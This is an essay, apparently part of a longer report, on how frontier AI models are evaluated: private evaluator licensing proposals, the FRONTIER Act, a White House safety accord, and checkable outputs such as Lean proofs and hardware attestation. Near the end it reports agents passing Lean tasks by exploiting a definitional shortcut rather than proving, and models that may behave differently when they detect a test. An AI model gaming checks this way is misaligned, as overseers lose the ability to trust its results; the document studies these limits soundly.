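Several proposals for regulating AI would use competition among private evaluators while the government keeps control through licensing. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed what they call regulatory markets in a 2023 paper. Governments would set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to choose a licensed regulator but could switch to another.

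Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, made the scheme voluntary. A government commission would license several private bodies, and a developer could ask one to certify that it met the body's safety standards. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the model could no longer sue the developer, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private body would audit the developer every year and could withdraw the protection. The commission would audit the private bodies in turn, and could revoke the licence of one that ignored violations. (Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes such schemes.)

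Ball recognises the danger that developers will flock to the most lenient body. To counter it, Ball proposes that if the commission revokes a body's licence, every developer that body certified should lose its legal protection, including those that did nothing wrong. This would give each developer a reason to avoid a body with careless clients.

How well this works depends on how likely a developer is to lose the legal protection. Suppose that a lenient body saves a developer $20 million a year and that the protection is worth $1 billion. If the chance of losing the protection is 1% a year, the expected loss is $10 million, and the developer still gains by using the lenient body. At 5%, the expected loss is $50 million, and the developer would do better to choose a different body. Serious harms are rare, so developers may well put the chance closer to 1%. The commission might also hesitate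 to revoke a licence when doing so would strip several blameless companies of their protection.

Private bodies would need people who understand frontier models, and many of those people have worked for the developers or own shares in them. Ball suggests making staff sell those shares, keeping recent industry employees off the boards, and capping the proportion of staff who come from industry. The cap could be hard to meet if auditors need the same skills as developers.

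California considered a similar scheme in SB 813, a bill that was introduced in 2025 and failed. The original version would have had the attorney general approve the private bodies and let developers seek certification from them. Certification would have helped a developer defend itself against lawsuits over injuries.

Connecticut has taken a smaller step with a pilot for independent verification organizations (IVOs). The pilot would be a good place to test how IVOs should get their clients. The state could let some developers choose their IVO, assign one at random to the rest, and compare how many planted faults each group's IVOs report. With few developers taking part, the result would be only suggestive, but it would still be useful because nobody yet has an answer for AI.

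### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is the main attempt to write IVOs into federal law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes duties that increase with the developer's size. Any company that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations must publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years, must also undergo an independent audit every year. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, must also retain an IVO.

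The annual auditor checks whether the developer follows its own published safety framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could do well in the audit, although the government would set minimum requirements. The IVO instead judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough, based on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe.

The IVO could see unredacted records at any time. If it decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. An evaluator under this law would therefore have a regulator's backing, as the auditors in Gujarat did.

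Under a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new official at the Commerce Department would license the IVOs. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and the rules would cover conflicts of interest and require IVOs to report their sources of funding. The annual auditor would not need a licence, but neither it nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other.

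The bill's rules on revoking licences change the evaluator's incentives more than the disclosure rules do. An IVO loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it can show that it had reported the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy, and that the developer failed to act. This raises *P* for a false pass, because the IVO could lose its whole business, and gives the IVO a reason to report weaknesses. But an IVO might protect itself by listing every weakness it can think of, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

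The developer would still choose its IVO. Trahan's summary includes no random assignment, no central fund and no limit on replacing an IVO that proves too strict. The bill addresses the problem indirectly by requiring the Comptroller General, who heads the GAO, to report to Congress every year on whether IVOs are independent of the industry and how to keep them so. If the first reports showed that developers were choosing lenient IVOs, Congress could add the missing safeguards, but by then the market would have established firms that could oppose the changes.

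The bill would also prevent states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. The summary lists Illinois's SB 315, which requires yearly audits, as one of the bill's targets. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's lead sponsor, presents this as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The restriction would also keep states from experimenting with stricter ways of choosing auditors.

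Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). One of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take it up in September and to add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). OpenAI backed the bill's independent audits in mid-September (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, 2026). As of 17 September, though, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

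Anthropic has circulated a rival bill in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. The Next Web reported that the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence and that safety advocates considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Without a licence to lose, an evaluator that passes a dangerous model risks only its reputation and whatever a court might make it pay. The options in Anthropic's own June framework, such as random assignment and pooled funding, would do more to protect an evaluator's independence.

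### The White House accord

Companies have meanwhile agreed to hire auditors without a law. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord on the most capable AI models. (Its title refers to "super intelligence", which is the administration's new term for AI in general.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

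1. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour, such as hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company responds.

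The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." However, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) reports that the signatories acknowledged it may make sense to write the measures into law later.

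The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. The quoted wording is the White House's, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

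Oddly, the deadlines allow a company to hire its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards for the controls under audit. That could be useful if the auditor presses for better standards, but an auditor that helps write them will later judge its own advice.

The board committee is the most promising part of the accord. If the committee also hired the auditor and set the fee, managers who want to release a model could not easily dismiss the auditor for objecting. But under the accord, the committee's task is to receive reports and oversee the response. Free Press Journal's *Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes the accord as saying that each company will "partner with" an outside auditor. None of the four layers requires anyone to publish what the auditor finds.

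The designs differ more in who licenses the evaluator than in who selects it.

| Design | Who licenses the evaluator | Who selects it | Who pays it | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets (Hadfield and Clark) | Government | Developer, which must pick one | Developer | Developer, by switching; government, by revoking the licence |
| Private governance (Ball) | Government commission | Developer, if it takes part | Developer, by implication | Developer, by leaving or switching; the commission, by revoking the licence |
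| SB 813 (failed) | State attorney general | Developer, if it takes part | Developer, by implication | Developer, by leaving; the attorney general, by withdrawing approval |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Nobody | Developer | Developer | Developer, at least between audits |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Commerce Department | Developer | Developer, by implication | Commerce Department, by revoking the licence; no stated limit on the developer |
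| White House accord | Nobody | Company | Company | Company |

In every row, the developer chooses the auditor, the same arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat. The licensed schemes try to compensate by raising the penalty for a false pass. The accord adds neither a penalty nor a repeat check, so an auditor's independence under it depends on the auditor's integrity, its reputation and the board committee.

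### Critics and supporters

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited assurance for AI and would profit if developers needed it. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece in Fortune, Desai (2026) welcomes the accord but objects that it does not define who is qualified to carry out assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise even if one hired a rigorous evaluator and the other hired the firm that had designed its controls, gave it a narrow task and got a favourable report.

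Desai wants evaluators to disclose their commercial ties before they start, explain their methods and submit to outside review of their quality, with accreditation where appropriate. The commercial interest behind this proposal is plain, and strict accreditation could shut out small nonprofits that know more about frontier models than accounting firms do. Desai partly concedes this, writing that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each have skills the other lacks. The objection to the accord is sound regardless of who makes it, because anyone can check that the four layers lack the definitions.

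The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Ball's proposal could have this effect, because a developer certified by a lenient body would gain protection from lawsuits, and its victims would lose the right to challenge the certificate in court. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events.

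Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, an account of a February 2026 workshop in Paris on IVOs, sets out the case for them. Supporters argue that governments are too slow and lack the expertise to regulate AI alone, and that companies left to themselves do not reliably put the public first. They also argue that competition would give licensed verifiers a reason to invent better evaluations. These would be valuable because evaluators today typically try a model on a handful of prompts, while real failures can emerge only after hundreds of exchanges with a user. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, also expects competing verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes", according to a Fathom statement on the FRONTIER Act. Fathom takes no money from corporations, including AI developers.

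Supporters and critics disagree most about what verifiers would compete on. Verifiers will try to please whoever hires them. An insurer that stands to lose money, or a hospital buying a diagnostic system, wants an accurate verdict and would pay more for a strict verifier. A developer in a hurry wants a quick pass. The race to the top that supporters predict is plausible where insurers or customers choose the verifier, and much less so where developers do.

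Fathom concedes that the market has not yet developed at scale and that industry demand is still weak. In the short run, this makes verifiers more dependent on each customer. If six companies buy most of the evaluations, a verifier that offends one of them could lose a sixth of its possible income and would find few other customers to replace it. And because catastrophes are rare, a verifier's record, like an insurer's, would show little about how well it guards against them.

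### Who checks the evaluators

If evaluators need checking, so does whoever checks them, and so on. The difficulty is finding a checker at each level that has no stake in the verdict and can tell whether it is right. The extra layers need not add much work. If each layer rechecks 10% of the work of the layer below, the total is 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + …, or at most about 1.11 times the work of the first layer, however many layers there are.

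Repeat checks are supported by the best evidence. The teams in Gujarat remeasured only a sample of readings, but no auditor knew which ones they would pick. New York's state auditors showed that repeat checks can also reveal a lax regulator. For frontier models, a public body could rerun part of an evaluation with the original settings, or ask a second evaluator who hasn't seen the first report to test the same model, preferably with different tests.

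An accreditation body examines whether an evaluator has competent staff, sound procedures and protection from conflicts of interest, but it usually doesn't review the evaluator's individual verdicts. Accreditors can have the same conflict of interest as evaluators if they compete for clients. EU law deals with this by having each member state name a single national accreditation body, so an evaluator in France can't choose among competing French accreditors. The national body may not seek profit or compete with the evaluators it accredits.

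Official approval of an evaluator does not guarantee a good check. The French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse hired TÜV Rheinland, an approved German body, to certify its quality system. The company secretly filled many implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid the evidence before the certifier's visits, which it knew about in advance. TÜV Rheinland mainly reviewed what the company chose to show it. French government inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010.

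Public inspection can go further because inspectors have legal powers and don't need to win clients. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. A compulsory levy funds the board, so the accounting firms cannot cut off its funding. Its 2023 inspections found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in about 46% of the audits reviewed. The board tends to pick riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Even so, these auditors were trained professionals who had detailed standards and a century of practice to draw on, and AI evaluators have neither.

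The FRONTIER Act's licences and yearly report to Congress provide parts of such a system. Trahan's office does not mention a programme for repeating the IVOs' tests, though the Commerce Department could perhaps create one through its oversight rules. Given the results in Gujarat, such a programme is the addition most likely to make IVOs honest while developers still choose them.

The chain of checkers can stop at one that the parties below it can neither choose nor pay, provided that others could repeat its measurements. The teams that remeasured chimneys in Gujarat might also have cheated, but they had little to gain, and anyone who doubted a reading could have gone back to the same chimney. Some claims about AI models can be checked in the same way. For example, a second team can rerun a model on a given test network to settle whether it can break in.

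The main judgement the FRONTIER Act asks of an IVO is whether a model's benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe. Nobody can check that by repeating a measurement, and another layer of experts would only add another opinion, quite possibly with the same mistakes. The last check on such judgements has to be open argument, which means publishing the IVO's reasons, any dissent among its staff and the developer's reply as fully as security allows, and leaving the decision to officials whom courts can overrule and voters can remove.

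## Whether some outputs can be checked without trusting the checker

Repeating a measurement on a frontier model takes skilled people and a lot of computing power. Some AI outputs come with evidence that is much easier to test, so it matters less who tests it.

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to send each point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to another point. It holds that such a map is reversible if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches small volumes, is the same nonzero number everywhere. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample that came from work by Anthropic's Claude Fable. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, gives the three coordinates of the new point:

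- *(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)*
- *y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)*
- *2x − 3x²y − x³z*

Anyone who knows some calculus can confirm that the determinant is always −2. Yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), for instance, *xy* is −3/2 and the first coordinate is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4.

Finding the map was far harder than checking it. Tao notes that 1,329 coefficients of the determinant must all vanish, while a general polynomial of this degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. But nobody has to know how Fable found the map to check it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed it with proof-checking software in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, in an entry dated the day of the announcement.

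Anthropic's model also solved a historical puzzle, and outsiders could check the solution themselves. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied "seed" numbers for widely used cryptographic standards without saying where they came from. Some people suspected that it had picked them to create a secret weakness. Anthropic's answer was that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes writing a separate program to test this answer. If the generator starts from 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd candidate it produces is the seed of the curve P-256.

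A coincidental match is practically impossible. Two years contain about 2<sup>26</sup> seconds, so allowing 2<sup>13</sup> candidates per second gives about 2<sup>39</sup> candidates. A seed has 160 bits, so the chance that any candidate would match a given seed by accident is about 2<sup>−121</sup>.

The program does not explain why about half of the valid seeds in the sequence never became part of a standard. Valsorda calculates that even if the NSA chose freely among timestamps and early candidates, it had barely 30 of the 70 bits of freedom needed for the attack that critics had proposed.

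### How a machine checks a proof

Most mathematical results don't reduce to a short calculation. For these, a proof assistant such as Lean can do the checking in three steps:

1. Someone writes the theorem in a formal language with exact rules. This is the formal statement.
2. A person or an AI model writes a proof in the same language, and the software expands it into a proof object, a complete record of every logical step.
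3. A small program called the kernel goes through the record. It accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, the definitions and the earlier steps.

Proof assistants can be huge, but under a principle called the de Bruijn criterion, people should need to trust only the small program that checks the finished proof. The tools that search for a proof can then be arbitrarily complicated and unreliable, because a mistake in them leads only to a rejected proof. The principle is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician who began the Automath proof-checking project in the 1960s.

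This lets people rely on a proof that nobody has read. In November 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. As stated in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (Kalai, 2026), the conjecture is that the number of edges needed to get from one corner of such a shape to any other is at most a polynomial in the number of dimensions and the number of sides. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, had not looked at the proof but believed the result because it came with a Lean certificate.

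People checked the Jacobian counterexample by hand, but this one is too large for that. According to an estimate Huiberts got from an AI model, writing out just the number of dimensions of the smallest shape would take about ten billion billion digits. Experts still want to understand the argument, and Kalai reports that one of them is planning an online seminar on it.

The disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026 required more trust in people. Erdős had conjectured a limit on how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and an OpenAI model found arrangements that exceed it. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) notes that nine mathematicians published a companion paper the day OpenAI announced the result. That paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), gives a simplified proof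 that the mathematicians had verified.

One of the nine, Daniel Litt, says two people at OpenAI asked for the check because Litt knew the relevant number theory. Another, Timothy Gowers, admits lacking the background to assess the disproof in detail. Most readers therefore relied on a few specialists, at least one of whom OpenAI had approached. But the disproof was public, so any other specialist could have exposed an error.

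Researchers later reduced that reliance. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a formal version of the disproof in 14,831 lines of Lean. The formal version assumes two older theorems, and the researchers compared their wording with the original sources by hand. A separate formal proof assumes the same two theorems, so both proofs would be unsound if either theorem were wrong.

| Result | How people checked it | What a reader still has to trust |
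|---|---|---|
| Jacobian counterexample | A short calculation | The reader's own algebra |
| Elliptic-curve seeds | Valsorda's program, which anyone can run | An argument about the unpublished seeds |
| Polynomial Hirsch disproof | Lean | The kernel and the formal statement |
| Unit distance disproof, when announced | Nine mathematicians | The specialists among them |

### Faults in the checking program

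Even a small kernel can have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel failed to check part of a definition. An older version of nanoda, a checker another programmer wrote in a different language, also accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because the faulty part of its design was copied from there.

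Knight and Leveson found the same problem in separately written programs, but here a proof exploited both faults at once. Separate checkers still helped. The current version of nanoda no longer had its bug, and it caught all the other kernel mistakes that an OpenAI researcher then found with the help of an AI specialised in cybersecurity.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional kernels that have come with Lean since October. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, and proved that it cannot accept a proof of a contradiction if a standard form of set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof, so the assurance is partly circular. Claude also wrote a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September. Anyone who checked it with con-leche alone would be relying on one family of models for both the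 proof and the checker.

*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) objects that users of Lean must also trust the compiler that built the kernel and the operating system beneath it. This is true, but the producer of a proof normally controls neither. *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (2026) argues that trust moves from each proof to one checker that all its users share and have examined for years. But a bug in a shared checker casts doubt on many proofs at once, and AI agents have become good at finding such bugs. Checking an important result with several kernels is therefore a sensible precaution.

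Even when anyone could check an output in principle, the checker also needs enough computing power to do it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about interpreting such claims, describes trying to compile the Fermat proof at Anthropic's request and quickly running out of memory. Anthropic, which had produced the proof, then provided temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

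### Proof-carrying code

In the 1990s George Necula, working with Peter Lee at Carnegie Mellon University, applied the same idea to software from unknown sources. Suppose an operating system lets other people's programs inspect network traffic. A faulty or malicious program could read private data or crash the machine. The usual defences are to monitor the program as it runs, which slows it down, or to accept programs only from trusted suppliers.

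With proof-carrying code, the recipient publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that the program may read only the current packet of data and write only to its own working memory. The producer sends the program together with a proof that it obeys the policy. The recipient's computer works out what needs proving from the program itself, checks the proof and then runs the program at full speed.

The producer has to find the proof, which is harder than the recipient's job of checking it. The recipient doesn't need to know who sent the program, which is all a digital signature would show. If someone alters the program on the way, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy.

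The proof shows only that the program follows the policy. A program could stay within its permitted memory and still count the packets wrongly. Similarly, an AI agent could prove that the small firm's invoice program rounds as the firm's written instructions require, even if those instructions misstate the tax rule.

### Whether the statement says what people meant

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no three positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. The Xena post gives a formal version that looks right but is false, because it uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and *a = b = c = 0* satisfies the equation. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) warns that an AI model could make this mistake and produce a formally certified proof that Fermat was wrong.

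A Lean expert would spot that error in seconds, but other statements rest on thousands of lines of definitions. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. According to Xena, about 5,600 lines of the code contain the definitions that determine the theorem's meaning. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups.

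AI models can also exploit a careless definition. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a group of agents that passed 34 of 71 Lean tasks by using a shortcut in a definition instead of a real proof. The kernel worked correctly each time, because the tasks as written allowed the shortcut.

A formal proof may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of its results came with Lean code. Xena found that in around 38 of those, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader told only that a paper "came with Lean" could easily have assumed so. A similar gap appeared in December, when OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. One counterexample is enough to refute the conjecture, but the papers say that there are infinitely many, and GeekRadar's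 *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the checked proof covers only one.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof. The theorem still holds if the formal statement is right, but anyone who wants to reuse the written argument can't rely on Lean's check to verify it.

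Software tests have the same weakness, and far more people depend on them. In SWE-bench Verified, AI models try to repair real faults in open-source programs, and a repair counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. Anyone can rerun the tests and get the same result. Software developers screened the tasks in 2024, but according to Epoch AI, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

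A test can give a misleading result if it requires a new function to have a name that the task never mentions. A good programmer would fail unless they happened to choose that name, while a model that had seen the original fix in training would pass. If 10% of the tests in a benchmark were like this, a model that solved every task without having seen the fixes would score about 90%, and a higher score would suggest memorisation. Rerunning the tests would give the same misleading result.

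### How far this reaches claims about safety

It is often easy to show that a model is unsafe. If a certain prompt makes it give working instructions for an attack, anyone with access to the model can try the prompt, and an expert can judge the answer. The prompt is a counterexample, like the three points in the Jacobian case. Showing that a model is safe is harder, because safety is a claim about every prompt, including those nobody has thought of, and no short calculation covers them all.

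A mathematical proof could cover all of a model's outputs only if someone could formally state the claim to be proved. This is feasible for some of the software around a model. A developer might prove that an agent's programs cannot contact any computer outside an approved list, much as Necula's code producers proved that their programs stayed within their memory. But nobody has a definition of "does not help someone build a biological weapon" that is exact enough to use in a proof.

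Developers can use attestation for a more modest purpose, to show that they ran a stated test on a stated model. With suitable hardware, it works like this:

1. The developer publishes a hash of the model, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the model. The evaluator publishes a hash of the test questions and the scoring program.
2. A chip with a protected area loads the model and the test and computes their hashes itself.
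3. The chip runs the test and signs a record of the hashes and the score, using a secret key that its manufacturer built in.
4. A reader checks the signature and compares the hashes with the published ones.

When an evaluation runs on a protected chip, the model and the questions can both stay secret. Readers don't have to trust the developer to report the score honestly, but they do have to trust the chip and its manufacturer. Researchers have broken this protection before, often with physical access to the machine, which a developer with its own data centre has. A cryptographic proof of the whole calculation can remove the need to trust the chip, but producing one has generally taken far more computing power than running the model.

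Attestation would expose a score that a developer had invented. If the public service also attested to its model's hash, customers could check whether they were getting the model that the developer had tested. But attestation wouldn't stop a developer from running 50 tests and publishing only the best result, unless the developer had committed in advance to publishing them all.

Attestation also can't show that the test was good. The questions might be too easy, or they might have been in the training data. Suppose a model refuses all 1,000 dangerous requests in an attested test. Its true failure rate on requests of that kind is probably below 0.3%, since a model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. At a million such requests a day, that still allows up to 3,000 daily failures. The result sets no such limit for other kinds of requests, or for a model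 that behaves differently when it detects a test.

Attestation can verify little about some of the evidence in safety reports. For Anthropic's staff survey, it could have shown which answers people gave and when they changed them, but it would not have revealed the weaknesses that METR found in the survey's design.

### Who writes the specification

The Jacobian counterexample refutes the strict requirement that a check counts only if a separate party makes it. If Fable had done the algebra itself and nobody else had looked, the check would have been just as sound, and any doubter could have repeated it in an afternoon. A defender of the requirement might reply that the doubter is then the separate party, but this reduces the requirement to a rule that people must be able to check what they rely on, which no longer calls for an evaluator, a licence or a fee.

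Separation between producer and evaluator still matters for machine-checked proofs. If a company wrote the statement, the proof and the kernel, an accepted proof would be a form of self-assessment. With OpenAI's mathematics, Lean's developers supplied the kernel, while OpenAI supplied the proofs and wrote the statements in its own Lean code. The kernel checks the proofs, so the statements most need an outside reader.

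Reading the formal statement is usually much less work than checking the proof. In Axiom's case, the 5,600 lines of essential definitions were about 2% of the code that the statement imported. Mathematicians can also agree on the wording before anyone has a proof to defend, for example by using Google DeepMind's public collection of formally stated conjectures. Anyone who later attempts a proof can then use the agreed statement.

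The same division of labour would suit much ordinary software, including the invoice program if an accountant supplies the correct totals and the agent can't change them.

Checking without trusting the checker works less well for the safety of a frontier model, because experts disagree about what the specification should contain. They would have to settle which dangers to test for, how hard the tests should be and what failure rate is tolerable, and each answer could decide whether the model passes. If a developer answers these questions alone, runs its own test on attested hardware and publishes the signed score, it has proved that the score is genuine but has still assessed itself.
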